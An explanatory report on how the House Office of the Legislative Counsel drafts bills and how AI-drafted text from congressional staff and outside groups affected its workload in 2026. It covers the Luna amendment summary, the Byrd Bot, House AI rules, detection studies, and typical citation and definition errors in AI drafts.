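# AI-drafted bills and the workload of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel in 2026

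## How the House's lawyers turn an idea into a bill

In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were writing bills with Claude and ChatGPT and passing them to the House's drafting lawyers. One person who had advised those lawyers on the technology told Politico that fixing an AI draft took the lawyers longer than writing the bill from scratch would have, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

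The lawyers work for the House Office of the Legislative Counsel (HOLC), a nonpartisan staff that turns members' policy ideas into the text of bills. The Senate has its own such office, and the legal scholars Cross and Gluck (2020) credit the two offices with drafting most federal legislation. Some reporters call the House office "OLC", an abbreviation that usually means an office in the Justice Department.

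### The office and its clients

*Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* (Ballou, 2022) traces HOLC to February 24, 1919, when it began as the Legislative Drafting Service. Ballou joined the office in 1983 and headed it from 2016 to 2024. HOLC now operates under Title V of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 (U.S. Code, *Office of Legislative Counsel*, 2022). In that law, Congress gave HOLC the purpose of helping the House, its committees and its members achieve "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". The Speaker appoints the Legislative Counsel, who heads the office, without regard to party and can dismiss them at will.

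The 1970 act requires HOLC to stay impartial on policy. The office may not argue for or against a bill, except when the Speaker or a committee asks it to comment on a proposal that directly affects its own work. The act also requires HOLC to give members and committees the confidentiality that any lawyer owes a client, which is why people in the House call them HOLC's clients. So an attorney who suspects that a chatbot produced a draft cannot tell a reporter whose draft it was.

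The act also lists what a client may ask for. HOLC helps committees prepare bills, amendments and reports, assists the House's negotiators when the two chambers settle their differences in conference, and sends up to two of its staff to the floor during debate if the member controlling the time wants them there. For individual members, it prepares drafts and gives advice on "drafts of legislation prepared by others", so checking other people's text has been part of the job since 1970. The act lets the Legislative Counsel, with the Speaker's approval, limit how much of the office's resources any one member's requests take up.

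HOLC had 78 attorneys in 2025 and divides them into teams by area of law. Ballou's career shows how narrow these areas can be. He started in foreign affairs, moved in 1986 to Native American issues, federal land and intelligence, and joined the tax team in 1996, where he specialized in pensions, health care, bonds and excise taxes, according to the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024). New attorneys first serve a formal two-year apprenticeship, typically under two senior colleagues, according to the *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* (April 2024).

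No House rule requires HOLC to prepare a bill before a member introduces it, so a member could introduce a bill written by a chatbot without showing it to a lawyer. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a January 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's in-house research arm, described use of the office as "nearly universal". That was well before ChatGPT, but the custom appears to have held.

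### One request, from idea to hopper

Suppose a member wants federal money to repair ferry landings that are falling apart in their coastal district. An aide emails HOLC, and the request goes to an attorney who handles that area of law.

Older guidance on the website of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel told clients that the attorney must first understand the problem, including its factual and legal setting, and then the solution the client has in mind. A bill may turn out to be unnecessary. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide for clients that the office revised in June, points out that an existing statute or regulation may already do what the client wants, or that the client might do better to press an agency to enforce the law differently. A member who only wants Congress to express a view can use a nonbinding resolution.

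If the client does want a law, the attorney has a list of questions, and the guide groups them by subject:

- **Scope.** Does a policy for "States" also cover the territories and the District of Columbia? Guam and Puerto Rico have ferries too. Does a rule about individuals reach corporations, such as a private ferry company?
- **Administration.** Which agency hands out the money? Should one agency run the program, or several, or a new one?
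- **Enforcement.** What happens to a town that spends its grant on something else? If there is a penalty, is it civil or criminal?
- **Timing.** Does the policy start on the day of enactment or later, and how much notice do agencies and private parties need?
- **Existing law.** Does some other statute conflict with the plan, so that the bill has to change it?

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges, not agencies, decide the best meaning of an ambiguous statute. *From Concept to Code* (Blaustein, 2025) describes a D.C. Bar event where two HOLC attorneys, Veena Srinivasa and Kathryn Swiss, discussed the consequences. "Ambiguity has changed completely how we counsel our clients," Swiss said. The two attorneys now also advise clients to decide how much authority they mean to give an agency and to make that clear in the draft.

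These are policy choices for the client to make. A lawyer with a duty of impartiality cannot guess at them, and an aide who has thought only about ferry landings may need to ask the member. Swiss called capturing the client's policy idea "the heart" of the drafting process, as distinct from putting the words into the right style.

The attorney next looks for an existing statute on the same subject and considers whether the new policy belongs inside it. One reason to amend the existing statute is that its definitions and enforcement provisions would be useful. If the policy is temporary, a freestanding bill may be better, because temporary provisions clutter a permanent law. When the client wants to start from an earlier bill, HOLC downloads the version posted on Congress.gov and works from it, Ballou told the Library of Congress.

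The attorney then drafts the text, usually putting the general rule first, followed by exceptions, special rules, transitional rules and definitions. A definition that says a term "means" A, B and C limits the term to those items, while "includes" leaves room for others. The guide recommends the singular because plurals can be ambiguous. Its example is "Drivers may not run red lights", which leaves room to argue that nobody breaks the rule until several drivers have run several lights. Srinivasa told the D.C. Bar audience that HOLC is not allowed to use AI tools in drafting, though it does have an internal tool for comparing drafts.

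The client gets the draft as a PDF locked against editing, with a Word copy, and sends back comments. Several rounds may follow. Their pace depends partly on other House business, because HOLC gives priority to bills close to a committee vote, floor action or a conference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. Warren Burke, Ballou's successor, said in his April 2025 *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that joint drafting sessions are also the main way the office teaches House staff to understand legislation, so that they can tell a member whether a bill does what the member wants. A client who already has a text and wants no legal review can now ask HOLC for formatting alone.

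When the sponsor is satisfied with the bill, they sign it and attach a statement of the constitutional authority for it, without which the bill clerk will not accept it. The bill then goes into the "hopper", a box at the clerk's desk on the House floor. It gets a number, and the Speaker, on the advice of the House Parliamentarian, refers it to one or more committees, normally the same day. From then on the text belongs to the House. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sponsor cannot change it, even to fix a small mistake, except by getting the bill amended when the House considers it.

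### How a bill changes an existing law

Federal law on most subjects is already extensive, so a new bill often consists largely of edits to existing statutes. The drafter writes these edits as amendatory instructions, which identify a place in a statute and specify what to strike, insert or renumber there.

Say that an invented law, the Small Harbors Act of 1998, already pays for harbor repairs, and that section 4(b) lets a federal official, "the Secretary", make grants to repair "(1) a public pier; or (2) a breakwater." To add ferry landings, the bill would read:

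> Section 4(b) of the Small Harbors Act of 1998 is amended—
>
> (1) in paragraph (1), by striking "or" at the end;
>
> (2) in paragraph (2), by striking the period at the end and inserting "; or"; and
>
> (3) by adding at the end the following:
>
> "(3) a public ferry landing.".

A policy change that can be stated in four words takes three instructions to draft, and each depends on the exact wording and punctuation of the old text. If Congress had already added a paragraph (3) for lighthouses in 2011, the "or" would no longer be at the end of paragraph (1), paragraph (2) would no longer end in a period, and the law would end up with two paragraphs numbered (3).

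Drafters distinguish the material "inside the quotes", which becomes part of the old law, from the instructions outside them. "This Act" means the Small Harbors Act inside the quotes but the new bill outside them, and "section 5" means section 5 of whichever one applies. The definitions that apply where the new text is inserted also apply to that text. If the 1998 act defines "State" as the 50 states and pays grants only for harbors in a State, a ferry landing in Puerto Rico gets nothing, and a reader could not learn this from the new bill alone.

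Lisa Castillo, another HOLC attorney, told the D.C. Bar audience that mistakes are more common in amendatory text and become more likely as drafting speeds up, Blaustein reported. To repair an error afterwards, Congress has to pass another law, which can, for instance, correct an effective date and apply the correction as if it had been in the original.

### Which text to amend

Before writing an instruction, the drafter has to know which document holds the law. For federal statutes there are several candidates.

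When Congress passes a law, the government first prints it as a separate pamphlet, called a slip law, and later binds the slip laws in order of passage in the *Statutes at Large*. Nobody updates either version when a later law amends the law. The United States Code, which dates from 1926, is the easiest place to look up a law because it arranges the general and permanent laws by subject, now in 54 titles, and its editors keep it current.

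The United States Code is often the wrong text to amend. The early Code only restated the underlying statutes. In 1947 Congress began to enact whole titles as law in their own right, repealing the acts they replaced. There are now 27 of these positive-law titles, half of the Code's total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code* (2026). In the other half, the Code is only prima facie evidence of the law. *Positive Law Codification*, from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the House office that edits the Code, explains that a court accepts the Code's wording until someone shows that the underlying act differs, in which case the act prevails.

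HOLC therefore tells drafters to amend the Code itself when a title is positive law, as in "section 32901 of title 49, United States Code". Otherwise, they are to amend the act, usually citing it by its short title, as in "section 325 of the Communications Act of 1934". For example, the list of functions in HOLC's own charter appears at section 281b of title 2 of the Code, but title 2 is not positive law, so a bill to change that list would have to amend section 503 of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970.

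The Code's section numbers seldom match the act's, and cross-references usually differ too, because the Code's editors adapt them to its numbering. Someone who copies a phrase from the Code into an instruction to strike it may be asking Congress to strike words that the act does not contain. More positive-law titles would remove this problem, but Congress enacts them slowly. Slides from the Federal Depository Library Program (FDLP, 2026) list the obstacles, including a long, multi-stage process, turnover among congressional staff, and few advocates for the work in a Congress that puts policy bills first.

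So for half of the Code, drafters can find the current text there, but only the act is authoritative, and its printed text is out of date. For example, Congress passed the Immigration and Nationality Act in 1952, added section 274A in 1986, and struck and replaced parts of that section in 1996. The 1952 slip law does not contain section 274A, and the current version appears in the Code as section 1324a of title 8.

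HOLC fills the gap with its Statute Compilations. Each contains the text of a public law outside the positive-law titles, updated with every later amendment, and keeps the act's own section numbers and wording. Ballou counted 2,452 of them on the Government Publishing Office's website in March 2024. The public and congressional aides can therefore use many of the same texts that HOLC's attorneys draft from, though an aide has to know to look there and not in the Code.

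### Ramseyers

A list of strikes and insertions is nearly unreadable on its own, even for the members voting on it, so the House has long required a comparison with existing law. Under the Ramseyer rule, named for an Iowa congressman and now clause 3(e) of House Rule XIII, a committee that reports a bill amending or repealing a statute must include in its report a comparative print of that statute. Deschler's Precedents' *Comparative Prints; The Ramseyer Rule* lists the accepted methods as struck-through type for omissions and italics for additions, parallel columns, or something similar. In the harbor example, members would see section 4(b) with a line through the "or" after "public pier" and the ferry landing in italics below. Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* describes a later rule that extends the requirement to amendments. That rule also requires a public document marking the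 differences when the House is to take up a text other than the one the committee reported.

A team inside HOLC makes these prints, known as Ramseyers, and also maintains the Statute Compilations. Preparing a Ramseyer tests the bill, because somebody has to apply every instruction to the current text of the law and will see any that do not fit. But the rule applies only once a committee reports a bill, and many bills never get that far. Before a bill is introduced, the attorney's own check is the main safeguard.

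### Drafts from outside

HOLC's attorneys were reading bills drafted by other people long before chatbots existed. The 1970 act was written on the assumption that members would bring in text written by others. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (Oleszek, 2014) lists executive agencies, state and local governments, citizens and interest groups among those who may take part in drafting. Only a member can introduce a bill, and the House uses the label "by request" for one that a member introduces on behalf of somebody else.

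The House Office of the Legislative Counsel (HOLC) does not provide services directly to the public, so a trade association's draft reaches an HOLC attorney only when a member's or committee's office adopts it and makes a request. The text may look finished, but the office may not know why its author chose "includes" over "means" or left out the territories. The attorney still needs answers to the questions about scope, agencies, penalties and dates, and has to work back to those questions from wording that neither the attorney nor the office wrote.

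## How AI-drafted text reaches the office

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) reports that the order of work in drafting tax law changed decades before chatbots. For much of the postwar period, the House's main tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before writing any statutory language, and the Ways and Means Committee could debate a tax bill as a set of concepts. In the mid-1990s, the committee began to require bill language before it met. More proposals came in from outside groups, and text could now be written before anyone had settled the policy.

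People who use a chatbot no longer need drafting skill, or the money to hire someone who has it, to write something that looks like a statute.

### What Politico's sources could know

Politico published Owen Dahlkamp's story on August 17, 2026. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with HOLC, according to The Next Web. Politico gave several people anonymity because they did not have permission to speak on the record.

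Others who appeared by name include Ballou, the former head of the office; Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with HOLC on its software; Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus, who helped design one of its tools; and Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute. None of them is a serving HOLC attorney. Burke, the current Legislative Counsel, declined to comment.

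Four congressional staffers who take part in drafting told Politico that AI use is becoming routine in the House. This is first-hand evidence of AI use in members' and committees' offices, before a draft goes to HOLC. One staffer added that people who use AI tend not to talk about it, because it still feels taboo. Ballou left HOLC in 2024, so his view that AI will miss fine legal distinctions is an expert's judgment of the tools and is little evidence of what attorneys received in 2026. The same is true of Schuman's statement that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law".

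The claim that made the story spread, that fixing AI-drafted text takes longer than drafting from scratch, comes from one anonymous person, whom The Next Web describes as an adviser to the office on the technology. Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) similarly describes "one person who advises congressional offices". But Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* attributes the remark to one of the four staffers, and says that the same person blamed people outside Congress for "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself". Gizmodo is probably wrong about the person's job, since the other two accounts agree. An adviser on technology does not do the redrafting, but could well have heard the complaint from many attorneys.

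The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to "Politico's sources", in the plural. *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*, from the Ukrainian news site NV, says that it happens "frequently". Nobody has published figures for how many AI drafts HOLC receives, how many hours an attorney spends on one, or how long the same bill would have taken to write from scratch.

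Burke had addressed the subject five months earlier, in written testimony in March. "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our ..." Burke wrote, adding that text from outside the office, whether a human or a computer produced it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. This is better evidence than the anonymous remark, because Burke runs the office and made the statement in writing to Congress. It is also a milder claim, because Burke grouped AI text with the drafts that lobbyists and agencies have always sent, and described the extra work from AI as still to come.

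### Four jobs for a chatbot

"Using AI to write laws" can mean at least four things, and an HOLC attorney receives AI-drafted text in only two of them.

An aide can use a chatbot for research without putting any of its words in a bill, in which case HOLC receives an ordinary request. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026, reports that Rep. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. Sen. Elizabeth Warren looks up demographic information with ChatGPT. Errors in this research can still take up an attorney's time. Staffers told the Post that the tools occasionally invent bills, and a client might ask HOLC to use one as a model.

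A chatbot can also summarize a bill or amendment for colleagues who will not read the text. An aide normally does this after HOLC has finished drafting, so HOLC's attorneys have no reason to see the summary. A bad summary may mislead members about what they are voting on, but it does not change the statute that a court will apply.

A Republican aide told the Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Some amendments to spending bills only move a few million dollars from one account to another, so a chatbot can get little wrong besides the amount and the name of the account. Others restrict what an agency may do with its money, and their wording becomes law if the amendment stays in the enacted bill. The Post does not report whether this aide's amendments went through HOLC.

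Finally, someone can ask a chatbot for a whole bill. This practice worried Politico's sources most, and it leaves the most decisions to the chatbot. A person who types "write a bill that funds repairs to ferry landings" has settled none of the questions that an HOLC attorney would ask. The chatbot will usually supply answers anyway, and they will look as deliberate as the rest of the bill, though the aide may not have thought about any of them. Politico also reported, according to Engadget, that staff who draft with AI are not forced to "learn the issue as deeply".

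The clearest public examples of AI-assisted bills come from state legislatures. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI to write legislation and for nearly everything else. An Arizona state representative used AI to help draft a bill on deepfakes that became law, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber of Congress.

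A congressional aide may generate a draft with a chatbot and attach it to a request to HOLC, or a trade association or advocacy group may generate one and give it to an aide, who passes it on. Both arrive as an email from a congressional office. When an outside group supplies the draft, the aide may not know that AI wrote it, in which case nobody who deals with the HOLC attorney knows.

### "Claude responded"

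The best-known case of AI use in the House this year involved a summary, though much of the coverage treated it as a case of AI-written law.

In June 2026, as the House prepared to debate the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, the Rules Committee told members to submit their amendments online. The committee decides which amendments reach the floor. Each submission needed an electronic copy of the amendment, which "should be provided by" HOLC, according to *Announcement for H.R. 8800* by committee chair Virginia Foxx (2026). The committee's public list, *H.R. 8800* (House Rules Committee, 2026), has 1,400 entries, each with a short summary separate from the amendment.

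The summary of one submission, from Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, contained a stray time, some question marks and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had evidently copied a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and pasted too much of it. The phrase "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)" appeared just before the time. Many summaries on the committee's list use that wording for amendments that repeat an existing bill, so the phrase was probably the end of the staffer's own message, which gave Claude an example to follow.

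On June 24, Washington Post reporter John Hudson posted a screenshot and joked that Luna had used Claude to write the amendment. Luna gave three explanations in quick succession, which Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling* lists in order. Luna first wrote that "my staff used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit", then deleted that post and wrote that the AI had done a "spell/grammar check" of the summary and had not touched the text of the amendment. In a third post, Luna wrote that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI" and that all bill text in the House comes from the legislative counsel's office, "which is prohibited from using AI" (quoted in The Advocate, 2026).

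The first version leaves open which text the staff had corrected. The amendment's own file helps to settle this. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is three pages long and would make the Secretary of Defense designate the military's support work at the southwest border as a named operation, with its own line in the budget. The footer on each page has a time and a file path that includes the letters "VHLC", apparently from HOLC's drafting system. Put next to the stray time in the summary, the file gives this sequence:

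- **June 22, 3:57 p.m.** The time in the footer of the amendment's text.
- **11:25 a.m., no date.** The time in the summary, just before "Claude responded:".
- **June 23, 11:26 a.m.** The date and time that appear to make up the digits in the name of the file on the committee's website.

The digits could mean something else, but another of Luna's amendments to the same bill supports this reading. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on who commands the evacuation of an embassy, has a footer time of 12:58 p.m. on June 18 and a file name that, read the same way, gives 3:56 p.m. that day. The committee's deadline was 5:00 p.m.

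Most likely, HOLC's text was ready on Monday afternoon, and on Tuesday morning an aide filling in the committee's form needed a summary, asked Claude for one, and submitted everything a minute later. Luna's second explanation is right about which text was involved, but Claude may have done more than a "spell/grammar check". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) also classifies the case as a summary.

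The file cannot show what Luna's office sent to HOLC before June 22. The office may have emailed two sentences describing the idea or sent three pages from a chatbot, and HOLC's finished text could look much the same either way. Luna's third explanation therefore doesn't work. Even if HOLC's attorneys never used AI (they are in fact testing Copilot), the ban would cover only what they write, so their clients could still send them AI-drafted text. The aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot and the staffers who spoke to Politico are counterexamples.

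Luna's office later corrected the summary. The House adopted the amendment by voice vote as part of a large package, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's running list of floor business.

### The Byrd Bot

The Republican Study Committee, a caucus of House conservatives, has a tool that is harder to classify. In January 2026 the group released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts and said it had used its own AI system. Rep. Jodey Arrington of Texas, chair of the House Budget Committee, called the system the "Byrd Bot".

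The name comes from the Senate's Byrd Rule. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, but a budget bill that uses a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule requires every provision in such a bill to affect the budget. In 2025, House Republicans lost several of their favorite policies from President Trump's tax and spending law because the Senate parliamentarian found them ineligible.

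Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group built the bot to go through documents and generate legislation that complies with the Byrd rule. The bot combines two of the four jobs, research into why the parliamentarian rejected earlier provisions and drafting of what the group's summary of its plan calls "compliant legislative text". That text could be anything from one provision to most of a bill. Arrington's description leans toward research, with people doing the writing. If the bot can identify potential challenges, Arrington said, "we can prepare the language".

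In January the group released a blueprint, not a bill, and Bloomberg Government does not report that any text from the bot had gone to HOLC. Still, the case shows that at least one organized group of members wants AI to produce statutory language and is willing to say so publicly. It also shows how narrow a purpose-built tool can be. A provision may satisfy the Byrd Rule and still amend the wrong section of the tax code, so an HOLC attorney would have to check for that error regardless of the bot's Byrd Rule assessment.

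### What the House lets its staff do

The House has cleared four chatbots for official work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer: Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Post's reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and obtained internal policies from both chambers.

The House has promoted Copilot more than any other AI tool. It bought 6,000 licenses in the summer of 2025 and encouraged staff to use them. At a hearing that December, Rep. Stephanie Bice, who chairs the subcommittee on modernization, said that 150 members' offices had licenses and that every House office could get them starting in January. Bice called the rollout "a game-changing first step", according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). By the time of the Post's story, staff were using roughly half of the licenses, and the House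 had extended the deal.

The figure of three thousand active Copilot licenses is a poor guide to how much AI-drafted text goes to HOLC. It could overstate the amount, because many people with Copilot will only use it to sort mail or polish a press release. It could also understate the amount, because it leaves out every other chatbot. A former senior Republican staffer told the Post that his office had paid for ChatGPT and Claude and let people use them as they pleased. "We just had a free-for-all," he said. Luna told the Post that staff also use Grok, which is not among the four chatbots the House has cleared.

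The House's rules on AI grew out of a private, bipartisan meeting in 2024, where about 150 chiefs of staff, House officers and outside experts discussed how much AI use to allow in legislative work. Under the current guidance, staff may not put sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions. They also may not use AI to finalize legislation. In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules could lose access to the tools or their job, or face a fine or prison.

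Most of the staffers the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone the House had disciplined. The office of the chief administrative officer, which would enforce the rules, would not comment on possible enforcement. Catching violations mostly depends on staffers reporting colleagues or themselves. Each office is supposed to have its own written AI policy before it gets Copilot, but the Post could not establish how many have one.

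Better enforcement would do little for HOLC, though, because the guidance requires human review only before a text is finalized. An aide who emails HOLC forty pages written by a chatbot has not finalized anything, so the aide's office can comply by leaving the review to the HOLC attorney. None of the restrictions the Post lists requires an aide to read an AI draft before sending it, or to tell HOLC where it came from.

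### Looking for AI in the published text

If offices won't say how much they use AI, researchers can look for traces of it in what Congress publishes. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026), Nicholas Decker used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage, to check the whole Congressional Record (the official account of proceedings) and the full text of every bill proposed in the 118th and 119th Congresses, which cover the period since January 2023.

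The main result was that AI had generated 25% of the documents submitted to the Congressional Record in the latest three months. That figure does not cover bills. Pangram judged about 3% of floor speeches to be largely AI-written, against 26% of "extensions of remarks", a part of the Record for material that members did not deliver aloud. Much of this material is ceremonial, such as congratulations to a constituent. AI use was much higher in the House than in the Senate, partly because House members submit more extensions.

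Decker found that members who used AI did not introduce more bills, after accounting for how productive they had been before. Decker also found no change in the ideological content of substantive bills. An early version of the post reported that staffers kept their AI habits when they changed offices, but Decker withdrew that result after finding a mistake in the statistics.

The numbers warrant some caution. Decker relies on Pangram's reputation for avoiding false positives, though one reader of the post doubted that the false positive rate could be zero, and Pangram supplied much of the detection for free. ChatGPT was already public when the 118th Congress began, so the sample includes no pre-chatbot Congress on which to test the detector. Even so, the gap between 3% and 26% is in the direction one would expect, since a tribute to a retiring fire chief is the sort of thing a busy aide would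 give to a chatbot.

An employee of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks AI in legislatures, praised the study in a comment but objected to measuring productivity by the number of bills introduced. AI could be affecting oversight, casework for constituents or the quality of legislation without changing that number.

A tribute goes from the member's office into the Record without passing through HOLC, so the detector is applied to the office's own prose. A bill has usually been through HOLC before it is introduced, and the more of an AI draft HOLC rewrites, the less AI text remains to detect. Suppose one aide sends HOLC a ten-page ferry bill written by a chatbot, and an attorney throws most of it out and redrafts it. Another aide sends a two-line email, and an attorney writes the same bill from scratch. Both introduced bills are largely an attorney's work, so a detector would have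 little basis for telling them apart, although the first may have taken the attorney twice as long.

The finding that members introduce no more bills than before has the same weakness. According to figures in The Next Web, HOLC prepared nearly three bills in the last Congress for every one that members introduced. If a chatbot leads an office to send HOLC five drafts instead of two, and the member still introduces one, Decker's count stays at one while HOLC has three more drafts to read.

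Decker concluded that there was no need so far to worry that AI is degrading Congress or influencing its legislation. That may be true of the bills that Congress publishes, and if so, HOLC deserves credit. Measuring how much AI-drafted text reaches the office would require running the detector on the drafts that clients attach to their requests. HOLC keeps those drafts confidential, so only the office and the clients who sent them could do this.

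## What goes wrong in an AI-drafted bill, and what it can cost in court

According to The Next Web, Politico's sources described three kinds of mistake in AI-drafted text: the wrong form of financial help, a definition that leaves people out, and a citation that does not match the law. Human drafters have made all three, and cases over some of their mistakes have reached the Supreme Court.

### Five ways to give someone $1,000

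Wade Ballou, the former head of HOLC, told Politico that AI has trouble choosing the right form of financial help, which could be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". A member who wants to "give ferry commuters $1,000" has not chosen one of these and may not know there is a choice.

A deduction lowers the income on which a person pays tax. An exclusion keeps a particular item, such as an employer's payment for a ferry pass, out of that income. A credit reduces the tax itself. An ordinary credit can't reduce the tax below zero, while the government pays out any unused part of a refundable credit in cash. A grant is a payment from a government agency, and the recipient generally owes tax on it unless the law provides otherwise.

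Take two commuters. A deckhand has $4,000 of taxable income, pays tax at 10% and owes $400. A surgeon owes tens of thousands and pays 35% on the last dollars earned. Leaving aside payroll and state taxes, this is what each would gain:

| What the bill provides | Gain for the deckhand | Gain for the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 deduction | $100 | $350 |
| $1,000 exclusion | $100 | $350 |
| $1,000 credit, not refundable | $400 | $1,000 |
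| $1,000 credit, refundable | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 grant, taxable | $900 | $650 |

The deduction and the exclusion give the same result here only under certain assumptions. The exclusion row holds only if an employer already pays for the pass and the payment now counts as income; a commuter whose employer pays nothing would gain nothing. The deduction row holds only if anyone can claim the deduction. If the bill makes it an itemized deduction, the deckhand, who takes the standard deduction like most people, would also gain nothing.

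A grant also needs an agency to take applications and usually needs Congress to fund it each year, while the IRS can keep allowing a tax credit until the law changes. The choice between them affects which committee handles the bill, because tax provisions go to Ways and Means.

A current chatbot can explain all this if asked, but an aide who types only the member's one-line idea may get a well-drafted deduction, with nothing in the text to suggest that the member wanted to help deckhands.

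### Who counts as a "State"

A person who works with HOLC gave Politico the example of a bill that defines "State" as only the 50 states, which can shut Washington, D.C., and tribal nations out of a federal program. If the bill left the word undefined, a court would have to work out the meaning from the rest of the law, because the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes, has no general definition of "State".

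The District has been left out of a federal law this way before. Section 1983 of title 42 of the Code is the main federal law under which people sue local officials who violate their constitutional rights. It used to cover officials acting under the law of "any State or Territory". In *District of Columbia v. Carter* (1973), a man sued under it, alleging that a D.C. police officer had beaten him. The Supreme Court held that the District was neither a State nor a Territory for this purpose. Congress added the District to the statute in 1979.

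A drafter can include the District of Columbia by adding a few words to the definition of "State", but including tribal nations takes more work. A grant formula based on each State's population or miles of coastline may give a strange result for a tribe whose land lies in three states, and the client may prefer a separate share of the money. Section 518 of the Clean Water Act, for example, lists the purposes for which the Environmental Protection Agency may treat a tribe as a State and sets conditions the tribe must meet.

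Sometimes the narrow definition is right. Congress may have a separate program for the territories, or the member may want to keep the cost down. A reviewer therefore cannot correct "the 50 States" like a spelling mistake, because someone first has to find out whether the client meant it.

### Words that are not in the law

Return to the invented Small Harbors Act of 1998. Suppose section 5 reads: "The Secretary may not pay more than $500,000 to any one harbor in a fiscal year." A member wants to raise the limit to $750,000, and a chatbot writes:

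> Section 5 of the Small Harbors Act of 1998 is amended by striking "shall not pay more than $500,000 to any harbor" and inserting "shall not pay more than $750,000 to any harbor".

The paraphrase is fair, but the instruction strikes words that do not appear in section 5, so read literally it changes nothing. It quotes "shall not" and "any harbor", where the old text has "may not" and "any one harbor".

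If Congress enacted it anyway, the editors of the United States Code would have to decide what to print. They sometimes carry out an amendment according to what they call the probable intent of Congress, and sometimes leave the old text alone and add a note that they could not execute the change. A court does not have to agree with either decision.

An instruction can also fail even when every quoted word is correct. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalog of errors by legal AI systems, has a category for citations that name the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph. *CLaw* (2025), a test of AI models on Chinese statutes, found that even the best performer, DeepSeek-R1, mixed in text from other clauses and recited outdated versions of the law.

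Errors that are hard to notice are worse. If section 5 mentions $500,000 twice, once as the limit for a harbor and once as the limit for a consultant's fee, "striking '$500,000'" could apply to either. If the chatbot cites section 6 by mistake, and section 6 also contains a $500,000 fine, the amendment raises the fine without any visible error.

According to The Next Web, Ari Hershowitz, a technologist who has worked with HOLC, called incorrect statutory references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our ...". Raw Story instead applies the remark to AI drafting without checks. The Next Web's version is narrower and easier to defend, because references are the part of a bill that most resembles computer code. Software can also test some of them. The House's comparison tool returns an error when it cannot confidently place a change, so it should return one for "shall not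 pay" but not for the fine.

### What chatbots remember of the law

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from its training data. Unless the chatbot looks up the statute or the user pastes it in, any statutory text it quotes in an amendatory instruction is reconstructed from those patterns. Obscure provisions appear in the training data much less often than famous ones, and perhaps in several versions, such as the original act, the Code's adaptation and a ten-year-old edition of the Code. The training data also has a cutoff date, so it doesn't include laws Congress has passed since.

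The accuracy of the reconstruction depends heavily on the model. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 models could recite 200 provisions of German law from memory, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the official text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0 on the provisions that German courts cite most, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini scored 17.4. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5 on a second set, taken from exam cases.

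Ninety is remarkable for recall, but an instruction to strike must quote the exact words. These were also some of the best-known provisions in German law. American statutes are probably better represented in training data, but the statute behind a harbor grant program is much less well known than the civil code.

The best models have almost stopped making the most notorious error, citing law that does not exist. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, invented one of 4,940. The worst of the small models invented 53% of the sections it cited.

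AI models can cite sections that exist but are the wrong ones. Even when they could search the statutes, the 13 proprietary models in the Thai test scored only 0.46 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching the sections the court had relied on. The scores were low partly because the models usually found most of the court's sections but also cited others. An extra citation does little harm in a legal opinion, but a bill that amends an extra section changes the law.

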